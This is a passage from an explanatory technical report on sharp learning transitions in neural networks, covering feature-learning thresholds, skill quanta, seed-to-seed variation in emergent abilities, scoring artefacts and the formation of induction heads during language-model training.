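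The effect also appeared in larger networks. When an image classifier was trained on 64 photographs with label noise, its first-layer weights shrank and its training changed clearly from the noise-free case, in which it behaved almost like a network with fixed features. An 18-layer network trained on the full set of photographs gained about 1.5 percentage points in test accuracy when 5% to 20% of the labels were redrawn at random at each step.

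This noise causes a change that might not happen without it, but the change may not be a jump. The input weights shrink gradually, and in the proof, a unit has left the initial regime once its weights have moved by a fixed small amount. The theory does not require the network's accuracy to change abruptly at that threshold.

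## What happens when features or skills differ in strength?

Most tasks require a network to learn many features or skills, which differ in how much they affect the answers or how often they come up. These differences are a form of quenched disorder. In models simple enough to solve, a network learns equally strong features together in one jump, but can learn unequal ones in a long series of separate jumps. The total error may then fall smoothly even though the error from each feature drops suddenly.

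### Hidden units with equal votes

A committee machine is a network in which each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1 and the answer is the majority value. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) calculates how well the best possible student can copy a teacher of this kind with two hidden units.

With little data, both of the student's hidden units learn the same weights, a blend of the teacher's two units that already predicts many answers. With more data the student specialises, meaning each hidden unit aligns with one particular teacher unit. A suitable order parameter is the difference between a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and with the other one. If the weights can take any value, this difference starts to grow from zero at about 2.04 examples per input dimension, so the transition is continuous. If the weights can only be +1 or −1, the best student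 jumps to a perfect copy of the teacher at about 1.54 examples per input dimension.

With many hidden units, the transition is first-order even for continuous weights. At about 7.65 examples per weight, the best student's error jumps down from a plateau of about 0.28. The units have equal votes, so none stands out as the one to learn first.

Aubin and colleagues also analyzed approximate message passing, which many physicists believe is the best efficient algorithm for such problems. It stays on the plateau well past the transition. To leave the plateau, it would need the number of examples per weight to grow at least in proportion to the number of hidden units.

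### Hidden units with unequal readouts

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, solved a more general case, though with approximations that they do not expect to be exact. Their teacher has *d* inputs and *k* hidden units, and gives the answer

y = (1/√k) Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x/√d) + noise

where *σ* is the activation function and *wⱼ* contains the *d* input weights of unit *j*. The readout weight *vⱼ* sets how strongly that unit affects the answer. The student has to find *kd* input weights. Barbier and colleagues increase *k* in proportion to *d*, so the amount of data has to grow as *d*², and their control parameter is *α* = *n*/*d*², where *n* is the number of examples. With 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, for example, *α* = 1 means 22,500 examples for 11,250 weights.

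The order parameter is a function, *Q(v)*, instead of a single number. It is the overlap between the student's and teacher's input weights for units with readout *v*. When data are scarce, *Q(v)* is zero for every *v*. The student can still learn the linear part of the teacher's output, and with some activation functions also the quadratic part, because these depend only on combinations of the teacher's weights. Everything else acts as noise. Tanh has no quadratic part, so with tanh units the error stays constant until the student specialises and then drops suddenly.

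If all readouts are equal, almost all units specialise together at one value of *α*. Barbier and colleagues tried readouts with four equally common values, ±3/√5 and ±1/√5. The student specialised to the stronger units first and the weaker ones later. The second transition, at *α* ≈ 5 for tanh units, had only a small effect on the error. This makes sense because a unit's influence on the error is proportional to the square of its readout, so the weaker half of the units accounts for only 10% of the variation that the hidden units produce in the answers.

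When readouts are drawn from a normal distribution, the student goes through an infinite sequence of transitions in the limit of large networks. With a given amount of data, it learns the units whose readouts exceed some size, and more data lowers this cut-off.

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to deeper networks. With two hidden layers, learning proceeds from the first layer to the second, because the student can't align with the second layer's units until it has learned something about the units that feed them. Equal readouts again produce a sharp jump, while normally distributed readouts produce a smoother change. Depth also makes the first-layer units differ in strength, even when all the readouts are equal, because each unit affects the answer through many random second-layer weights.

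### How one jump can trigger the next

A later paper gives a simple condition for when the student can learn each feature, meaning the input weights of one teacher unit. In Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, the squared readouts add up to 1, and the best student can learn feature *i* only if

(n/d) vᵢ² / (Δ + ε) > λ

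Here *Δ* is the variance of the label noise, *ε* is the student's remaining error and *λ* is a constant that depends on the activation function. The formula applies to activation functions without a quadratic part, such as tanh. When a feature crosses the threshold, its overlap jumps from zero to a positive value. The derivation is not rigorous, but its results agreed with simulations of networks with about 100 to 200 inputs.

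The remaining error *ε* couples the features. Features the student has not learned act as noise on all the others, so learning one brings the rest closer to their thresholds. The positive coupling *J* had the same effect in the random-field magnet.

We can use the formula to estimate when one jump sets off a chain. Suppose that feature *i* has just reached its threshold and the student learns it completely. The error then falls by at most *vᵢ²*, so the next feature can follow at the same amount of data only if

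vᵢ₊₁² / vᵢ² ≥ 1 − vᵢ²/(Δ + ε)

The chain therefore continues if learning one feature lowers the noise by a larger percentage than the drop in strength to the next feature. In an example with 100 features and little label noise, the squared readouts are evenly spaced and the strongest is twice the weakest. The second feature is about 0.5% weaker than the first, but learning the first can lower the noise by about 1.3%. The student then learns the second feature at once, and the others follow in the same way. A moderate spread might therefore leave the collective jump intact, although this estimate ignores the part of each feature that the student still gets wrong after the jump.

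With a long-tailed distribution, however, the chain stops, and the student needs more data for each new feature. For example, if the readouts fall as 1/*i*, the 11th feature's squared readout is 17% smaller than the 10th's. Learning the 10th removes at most about 10% of the remaining error, which is too little to make up the difference. As in the random-field magnet, the outcome depends on the spread of the thresholds relative to the coupling strength.

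The four-value example also fits this estimate. Its label-noise variance was 0.1, so learning the stronger units can reduce the total noise from at most 1.1 to about 0.2, a factor of at most 5.5. The weaker units have squared readouts nine times smaller, so they still need at least 9/5.5 ≈ 1.6 times as much data as the stronger ones.

These separate transitions resemble smearing in a magnet whose slabs each order at their own temperature. Like an infinite slab, a hidden unit can have its own sharp transition, because the theory takes its number of weights, *d*, to infinity. But a slab's ordering temperature depends mainly on its own thickness, whereas a feature's threshold also depends on which other features the student has already learned. All the units learn from the same data, and their contributions to each answer are mixed.

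For readouts that fall as *i*^(−*β*), with *β* above 1/2, Nguyen and Barbier found that the number of learnable features grows as (*n/d*)^(1/(2*β*)). The error falls as *n*^(1/(2*β*) − 1) until the student has learned all the features, and as 1/*n* after that. With *β* = 1, the error first falls as 1/√*n*. On a finer scale, this curve is a series of small drops, one for each feature.

### Does training find the specialised state?

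The theory describes the best possible student, and most of the simulations that confirm it started near the teacher's weights. These simulations show that the specialised state exists and has the predicted error, but not that training from random weights would reach it.

Barbier and colleagues tested this with their one-hidden-layer networks, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from the Bayesian posterior. When the readouts took only one or a few values, both methods quickly plateaued at the error the theory predicts for students that have not specialised. The time needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with *d*. In one test they gave the student up to five times as many hidden units as the teacher. This lowered the plateau but did not help the student specialise in a reasonable time.

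In large networks with equal readouts, the best state can jump at a certain amount of data while the state that training reaches stays the same. Unequal readouts seem to help. Adam did better with normally distributed readouts, with no clear sign of exponentially long waits, but Barbier and colleagues consider these tests inconclusive.

Nguyen and Barbier's experiments with Adam are more encouraging. They used a teacher with 100 hidden units and readouts that fell as 1/*i*. When students had about as many hidden units as there were learnable features, their error scaled with data nearly as predicted. Wider students did worse because they also fitted noise in the directions of features that the data could not identify. Experiments with only wide students would therefore show the predicted curve less clearly.

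### Skills of unequal frequency

Features can also differ in how often they are useful. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn discrete units of knowledge, which they call quanta, starting with the most frequently used. If the frequencies follow a power law, the total loss also falls as a power law, even if the network learns each quantum suddenly. They sorted language models' behaviour into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly fit this prediction.

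The derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose that skill *k* comes up in a share *pₖ* of the examples, with

pₖ = A k^(−(a+1))

where *a* is positive and *A* makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that the network learns each skill in a single step, after a time inversely proportional to its frequency:

tₖ = t₁ k^(a+1)

By time *t*, the network has learned the first *K* = (*t/t₁*)^(1/(*a*+1)) skills. If each example that needs an unlearned skill adds 1 to the loss and every other example adds 0, the average loss is the total frequency of the skills that remain:

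L = Σ pₖ over k > K ≈ (A/a) K^(−a) = (A/a) (t/t₁)^(−a/(a+1))

For example, if *a* = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/*k*² and the loss should fall as 1/√*t*. We assume the network learns the first skill at step 100.

| Skill | Share of examples | Step at which the network learns it | Loss afterwards | Relative drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 100 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 2 | 15% | 400 | 0.24 | 39% |
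| 10 | 0.6% | 10,000 | 0.058 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 1,000,000 | 0.0061 | 1% |

Between steps 10,000 and 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of almost ten, as the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in time. The first two drops would be obvious in a plot of the loss, but the hundredth would probably be invisible. Accuracy measured on skill 100 alone would still jump from zero to 100% at step 1,000,000.

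### A solvable model of many parity tasks

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives these laws for a task that Michaud and colleagues introduced. Each input is a label naming one of several skills, followed by 32 random bits. Each skill requires the network to find three particular bits and decide whether their sum is odd or even. The skills' frequencies follow a power law.

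In the solvable model, the strength of a skill is the product of two weights, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. If *r* is the initial strength as a share of its final value, the strength at time *t* is

1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) e^(−c pₖ t))

where *c* combines the learning rate and other constants. This is an S-shaped curve, and a lower frequency only stretches it in time. The loss therefore has the same exponent as if each skill were a true step.

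But the individual curves are not very sharp. With an initial strength of one-millionth, the rise from 5% to 95% takes about 43% as long as it takes to reach the midpoint. In the example above, skill 11 would reach its midpoint only 21% later than skill 10, so the two rises would overlap. Smaller initial weights sharpen the curves, but only logarithmically. By the physicist's definition, each skill's rise in this model is a crossover because it is smooth.

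The model works well for small networks. Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a two-layer network trained on a single skill, and the model then predicted fairly accurately when a similar network would acquire each of five skills. A small transformer also learned the *k*th skill after a time proportional to *k*^(*a*+1). They estimated that the two-layer network needs about 800 examples and four hidden units per skill. The loss then falls with the same exponent for data as for time, but faster with width, as *N*^(−*a*) for *N* hidden units.

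The networks took longer than the model to perfect each skill, because several hidden units contributed to it and grew at different rates. They also learned more abruptly than the model as the amount of data increased. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise. When width limited learning, results varied a lot between runs, because some networks used their few hidden units for a rare skill before a more common one.

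### Proofs for gradient descent

The skills in the parity model are independent by construction, since each input involves only one of them. In an ordinary network, every hidden unit can respond to every example, so independence needs a proof.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, studied a two-layer student network that learns from a teacher with many units of unequal strength. Training uses one new example per step. The teacher's units point in directions at right angles to one another, and their activation function is symmetric, with no linear or quadratic part. A student unit could be drawn towards several teacher units at once, but they proved that this has little effect. Once a student unit has matched a teacher unit, that teacher unit's contribution to the error disappears and no longer attracts the other student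 units.

The proof also establishes that the student learns each teacher unit suddenly. In the simplest case, their formula for the learning time *T* corresponds to a squared overlap that grows as

y(t) = y₀ / (1 − t/T)

until it is close to 1. A random starting direction in *d* dimensions has a squared overlap *y₀* of about 1/*d*. With 10,000 dimensions, the squared overlap is still only about 0.01 when 99% of the time has passed, so nearly all the learning happens in the last 1%. This transition sharpens quickly as the dimension grows, unlike the S-shaped curves of the parity model.

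The learning time is inversely proportional to the teacher unit's strength and, in this case, to *y₀*. A lucky start can therefore lead the student to learn a weaker unit before a slightly stronger one. If the strengths fall as *p*^(−*β*) with *β* above 1/2, the student learns unit *p* after a time proportional to *p^β*, apart from logarithmic factors, and the total loss falls as

t^(−(2β − 1)/β)

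With *β* = 1, the loss falls as 1/*t*, compared with 1/√*t* in the numerical case above. The contributions to the loss fall as 1/*p*² in both cases, but the rates differ because a unit's learning time here depends on its strength, while its contribution to the loss is its strength squared.

This is strong evidence that sharp transitions can occur in real gradient descent even when the loss curve is smooth, at least in two-layer networks. The theorem requires a very small learning rate and far fewer teacher units than input dimensions, so it does not cover the wide networks that Barbier and colleagues studied. Experiments in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) produced a similar power-law curve for networks whose units square their inputs, when the strengths of the teacher's units decayed smoothly.

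### Skills that depend on one another

Interactions between skills can change how quickly the total loss falls without making it jump. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the loss usually falls faster with training steps, *t*, than the quanta model predicts. The paper proposes the Domino model, in which the network learns skills one after another. If each skill takes about equally long, the number learned grows in proportion to *t*, and the loss falls as *t*^(−*a*) instead of the quanta model's *t*^(−*a*/(*a*+1)). This seems closer to published measurements, although the paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes them.

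Nguyen and Barbier's threshold formula implies something similar for data. When label noise is negligible, the noise comes mainly from features the student has not learned, so it shrinks as the student learns more. The number of learnable features then grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, faster than when label noise dominates.

A shared prerequisite can restore a collective jump. Suppose that every skill in the numerical case also requires a common ability, as many language skills might require grammar, and that the network acquires it at step 10,000. If the network has already been learning the other parts of the skills, ten skills start to work at once, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.058 in a single step. If it can only begin learning those parts at step 10,000, the same fall takes another 10,000 steps. Much later, the loss follows nearly the same power law as it would without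 the prerequisite, so a fit to the end of the curve would not reveal the jump.

The prerequisite may also affect only the rarer skills. Suppose skills 11 to 100 all require an ability that the network acquires at step 1,000,000. The loss would stay at 0.058 for 990,000 steps and then fall by about nine-tenths. That drop is small in absolute terms, but 90 skills would appear at once.

Nguyen and Barbier solve an example of a shared prerequisite, in which the teacher has two hidden layers. The second layer's features take their inputs from the first layer, which has *k₁* units. Until the number of examples is of order *k₁d*, the student learns nothing about either layer beyond the linear part of the answer. It then learns the first layer and the strongest features of the second in a single jump, however unequal the readouts are.

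## Why can one training run jump when the average over runs does not?

Averaging over training runs can hide jumps, just as averaging over skills can. Training even one language model is expensive, so averages over runs are rare, and most published curves of ability against size show a single model at each size. On some tests, these curves stay near zero over a range of sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers call abilities that follow this pattern emergent.

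In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks at each size to see how much of this sharpness comes from the random seed. Runs of the same network often fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The share of successes generally changed gradually with size, but a curve through one run per size could still jump.

### Two clusters of runs

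Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, it adds long numbers and writes the digits of the answer in reverse order, with a marker for each digit's position. The counting sequences had a length of at most 30 in training and 60 in the test, and the addition problems had at most 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

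They trained 250 networks of each size on counting and 200 on addition, and varied depth and width separately. They measured width as the number of attention heads, the parallel parts of each layer that select which earlier tokens to use.

The training examples do not determine what a network does with longer inputs. One-layer counting networks were nearly perfect at length 30, but all failed at length 60. Whether larger networks learned a rule that also worked on longer inputs depended on the seed.

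The revised version of the paper, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), adds a grammar task in which the competing rules are known. The network turns statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", but a network that always moves the first auxiliary verb begins with "Doesn't". The questions in the training data fit both rules. On sentences where the rules give different questions, a network scores about 100% if it has learned the correct rule and about 0% if it has learned the other, so scores from different runs can be expected to form two clusters.

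In the addition task, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

As four-layer networks became wider, their mean accuracy at counting fell over a range of widths and then recovered. Among runs that scored above 50%, accuracy kept rising with width, so the mean fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A single run at each width could have suggested that wider networks were simply worse at counting.

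### A worked example

Suppose failing runs score 5% and successful runs score 85% at every size, and the chance of success rises in equal steps from 20% to 80%. The last two columns show results a researcher might get by training one network per size.

| Size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score | One run per size, example A | One run per size, example B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
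| 1 | 20% | 21% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 32% | 31% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 44% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 | 56% | 50% | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 68% | 59% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 6 | 80% | 69% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The mean rises by about ten points at each step. The most common score, or mode, jumps by 80 points when the chance of success passes 50%, although nothing special happens to the networks at that point. Example A looks like an ability that emerges at size 5.

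If the runs are independent, about 31% of single-run curves have one clean jump, which could come after any of the first five sizes. About 68% fall back at least once, as in example B. With only three sizes and success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, one clean jump appears in 64% of curves, and 20% fall back. Testing fewer sizes therefore makes an ability seem to emerge more sharply.

This also gives a rough test of the explanation. If larger models almost never lose an ability that smaller ones have, even in a family with many sizes, the chance of success must rise quite steeply.

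Zhao and colleagues found both abrupt and gradual curves in their data. They plotted a separate curve across sizes for each seed number and picked out the two extremes among the 250 counting curves. The most abrupt stayed low and then jumped, while the most linear rose steadily. They also point out that a shared seed number doesn't link networks of different sizes, because it gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different widths.

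The mean in this example behaves like the average magnetisation of a small magnet near a first-order transition, except that the share of runs in each state depends on where training ends up rather than on which state is best. This share may also depend on how long training lasts, since a run with a long random delay before its jump counts as a failure if training stops first. If the chance of jumping were the same at every step, training about seven times longer would raise the share of successes from 20% to 80%.

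### The second cluster appears abruptly

The split into two clusters appeared suddenly as network size increased, without the low cluster first drifting upwards and dividing. In the addition task, the smallest networks all failed on the longer numbers. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in networks with eight heads, and at two heads in networks with six layers. Most runs still failed at these sizes, and the mode jumped only in larger networks.

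Zhao and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the runs' scores would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The distance to the largest network's distribution dropped sharply when the second cluster appeared, then changed more gradually while the mode jumped. They interpret the point where the second cluster appeared as the minimum capacity the task requires. It resembles the point where a second well first forms in the free energy.

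It is hard to tell how abrupt this is, because depth can only change by whole layers. With a success rate of 1%, a set of 200 runs would have no successes about 13% of the time, so a few successes might be possible below the apparent threshold. The one-layer counting networks are better evidence for a true minimum, since none succeeded at any width.

### Could the scoring create the jump?

There is an older explanation for emergent abilities that does not involve seeds. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If each token is correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent, an answer of *L* tokens is entirely correct with probability

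accuracy = p^L

The loss per token is −ln *p*, which typically falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose that it starts at 0.8 and halves with every tenfold increase in size:

| Parameters | Chance that a token is correct | 5-token answer all correct | 20-token answer all correct | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 45% | 2% | 0.00001% | 11.0 |
| 1 billion | 67% | 14% | 0.03% | 6.6 |
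| 10 billion | 82% | 37% | 2% | 3.6 |
| 100 billion | 90% | 61% | 14% | 1.9 |
| 1 trillion | 95% | 78% | 37% | 1.0 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as models grow, but accuracy on 20-token answers seems to rise sharply at around 10 billion parameters. A small test makes the rise look even sharper, because with 50 questions the 10-billion-parameter model has about a 40% chance of scoring zero.

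Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent in an earlier list appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. For one model family, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities.

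"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that apparent jumps in ability can come from the choice of score. This is convincing for long exact answers, and the paper even produces "emergent" abilities in image networks by using a harsh enough score. But it states that language models could still have real emergent abilities. It also had only one trained model at each size of GPT-3, so its analysis could not reveal differences between seeds.

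Other researchers have found jumps that remain when performance is measured with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Performance began to improve once the general language-modelling loss fell below a certain value, whether the measure was accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct option.

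The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps on BIG-Bench. Their emergence score divides the total range of a curve by its typical step, based on the median. Task scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give an emergence score of only 8.5, below their threshold, even though the last step is 70 percentage points.

### Do the clusters survive continuous scoring?

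All-or-nothing scoring could in principle create clusters of runs as well as jumps. Suppose the per-token error rates of many runs form a single bell curve on a roughly logarithmic scale, with a median of 2% and two-thirds of the runs between 0.2% and 17%. On 40-token answers, about a third would score below 10% and about a fifth above 90%, with the rest spread thinly in between. A histogram of accuracy would then show two peaks, although the runs differ only in degree.

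Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with a different score. For each answer, they took the lowest probability that the network gave to any correct token, then averaged these values over answers. The runs often still formed two clusters, in both counting and addition. This score has no threshold, but one bad token still determines the result for a whole answer. Loss is a better check because it adds up the errors of all the tokens.

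The clearest result with loss comes from their experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. They reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions in the style of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The first version of the paper used 20 reinitialisations for each mixture, and the revised version used 80.

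| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Test accuracy across runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | near zero for most runs |
| 10% | one cluster near zero, another at or above 25% |
| more than 20% | around 25% or above for all runs |

At 10%, the loss also formed more than one cluster, which Zhao and colleagues confirmed with Hartigan's dip test. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the results and that of the closest single-peaked distribution (*Z-Dip*, 2025). The *p*-value was below 0.001, so a single-peaked distribution would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tests. Because the loss clusters too, the accuracy threshold can't be the only cause of the clusters, at least for this model and mixture. For addition, the only evidence from loss is density plots judged by eye.

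The dip test is less useful for ruling clusters out. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) reports that it can miss two clusters of very unequal size. In one such case, the dip test gave *p* = 0.234, while another test for multiple peaks gave *p* < 0.002. So the dip test is least reliable when a second cluster has just appeared and contains only a few runs.

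The Qwen experiment is also weaker evidence about emergent abilities than the clusters might suggest. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so many of the "successful" runs may have learned little more than to answer with one of them. The original model scored 39.5% before Zhao and colleagues replaced its last layers, and the new training did not fully restore its ability. All the runs also shared the original model's trained lower layers. The experiment therefore measures luck in relearning how to use existing knowledge, and independent runs trained from scratch could vary more or less.

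The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are less settled. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, all 20 runs beat chance. For much smaller shares, the first version of the paper described a gradual transition without clear clusters. The revised version, also with 20 runs per mixture, reports clusters in both accuracy and loss.

### Language models trained from scratch

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of shared layers by using Pythia, a family of language models with ten independently trained runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, whereas all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. In the successful run that the paper plotted, the probability of the correct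 number stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model, so the jump did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt per task, and ten runs are too few to measure how the chance of success changes with size. Still, the results fit the account of Zhao and colleagues quite well, and the models shared no trained layers.

Benchmark averages vary much less between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 Pythia runs at the same five sizes and found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. It identified only two outliers, both with sudden spikes in training loss. Its threshold for outliers, two standard deviations from the mean, could not have detected runs splitting evenly into two groups, because each run would then lie only about one standard deviation from the mean. But the accuracy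 curves also showed little spread.

Runs with similar average scores can have different abilities. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers from models trained with different seeds, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only about 0.5 on two science benchmarks. If each run happens to learn different skills, an average over many questions can be stable even though some of the skills are all-or-nothing.

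In larger models, the difference between runs is sometimes small and sometimes large. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by only 0.5 points on a broad average. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when all of them saw the data in the same order. Neither result shows whether the runs form clusters. A sudden change also need not depend on chance. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that one kind of attention head formed at nearly the same step in all three seeds tested.

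### What one run per size can show

A successful run proves that a network of that size can learn the task under those training conditions. A single failure is weak evidence that it cannot, because one run in five would fail even if the success rate were 80%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs succeed, a researcher would need 59 failures in a row.

The network size at which a single-run curve jumps is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum capacity a task requires. In the worked example, the jump could appear after any of the first five sizes, although some networks succeed even at the smallest. A fall in the curve could mean either that larger networks are worse at the task or that one run was unlucky.

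A single run is more informative about quantities that vary little between seeds, such as the average over a broad set of tests. The usual error bars do not measure variation between seeds, because they reflect only the choice of test questions. In one fine-tuning project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the error from the choice of questions was 3.4 percentage points, but the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

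A few extra runs help only a little when the outcomes form two clusters. In the worked example, at a 50% success rate, the mean of five runs has a standard error of 18 percentage points, which is larger than the real difference between neighbouring sizes. With 250 runs, the error falls to about 2.5 points. Publishing each run's score as well as the mean would show whether the outcomes form two clusters.

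Even with one run per size, a continuous score such as loss can show whether an apparent jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring. If the jump remains under a continuous score, it takes runs with more seeds to tell whether it is typical of that size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise concludes that better scores reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it.

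## Are sharp changes seen when language models are trained?

It is easy to save copies of a language model during a single training run, so most evidence about sharp changes in these models is about changes over training time. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, training for longer is almost the same as training on more data, because the model usually sees each text only about once.

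### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the head makes "sat" more likely as the next word. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head uses these records to find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and raises that token's probability. This works even for random tokens, so the mechanism doesn't depend on having memorized common phrases.

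In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured as the difference in loss between the 500th token of a text and the 50th. When they changed the architecture in a way that altered when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed to match. The evidence that the heads cause most of the improvement is strong for small models, but mainly correlational for large ones.

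The change also produced a visible bump in the training loss. Most documents repeat names and phrases, so learning to copy them lowers the loss almost everywhere, whereas a rarely used skill would hardly affect the total.

### How abrupt is the change?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) places the change in the 2022 experiments at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the ordinary training runs of *What Survives the Reset* (2026), induction heads formed between about 15 and 30 million words. In both cases the amount of training doubled during the change, so the change took as long as all the training before it. It looks like a step when training is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

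The steepness of the induction-head curve is weak evidence for a true transition, because a smooth curve, such as the rise of each skill in the parity model, can be even steeper.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided training into stages without deciding in advance what to look for. They estimated the local learning coefficient, the complexity measure *λ* from the free-energy formula for the pentagon and hexagon. If *V* is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the best, then for small *ε*, apart from logarithmic factors,

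V ∝ ε^λ

Hoogland and colleagues placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate briefly stopped changing. For a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common three- and four-token phrases and began to use position |
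| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and the use of earlier text improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The two kinds of head took 10,500 steps to form, longer than all the training before them. They had begun to work together before step 6,500, when neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed it. Other runs gave similar stages. The method picks out changes that the loss may not show, but it does not test whether any of them is a jump. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. Their theory compares the stages to transitions in the Bayesian posterior that raise *λ*, which does not explain why the estimate of *λ* fell during the third stage.

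*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports a similar order of events in models trained on artificial sequences. The models first used the frequencies of single tokens, then switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. The simpler solution seemed to delay learning of the better one.

The spacing between saved copies of a model limits what such studies can detect. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found that the public copies of Pythia were too far apart to follow the formation of induction heads, so it used a new training run with more frequent saves. An apparent jump between two neighbouring public copies may therefore be a gradual change that happened between them.

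The choice of head to measure also matters. *What Survives the Reset* compared three seeds of a model with 144 heads. Twelve heads became induction heads in at least one run, but none did in all three. Averaging one head's score over seeds would therefore hide much of the change, whereas the score of each run's strongest induction head would show it.

### How the data affect the timing

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain why learning to attend to a few tokens tends to be sudden. In their simplest model, only one of *T* tokens matters, and each token is a list of *d* numbers. The network has to learn where to look and what to do with what it finds. Let *a* be the extra attention score of the relevant token and *w* the progress of the other weights. Near the start,

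dw/dt ≈ (1 + a)/(T√d)

da/dt ≈ w/(T√d)

Attention cannot improve until *w* has begun to grow, and *w* grows slowly because the network at first spreads its attention over all *T* tokens. Once *w* has begun to grow and attention improves, each speeds up the other. The loss stays on a plateau for a time roughly proportional to *T*√*d* and then drops. There is no barrier to cross, so the delay resembles that of the three-layer network with tiny weights and no penalty.

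Repeating the relevant token *B* times within a sequence shortens the plateau by a factor of about *B*. Zucchet and colleagues also trained small transformers on a recall task that requires an induction head. The jump came up to four times sooner when tokens were repeated within a sequence, and up to twice as soon when some tokens appeared more often across sequences. With too much repetition, the networks learned shortcuts that failed on data without repetition, although accuracy on such data sometimes recovered late in training, as in grokking.

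Natural text is less tidy. For *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama and colleagues trained models on web text and found that the number of steps before induction heads appear is approximately

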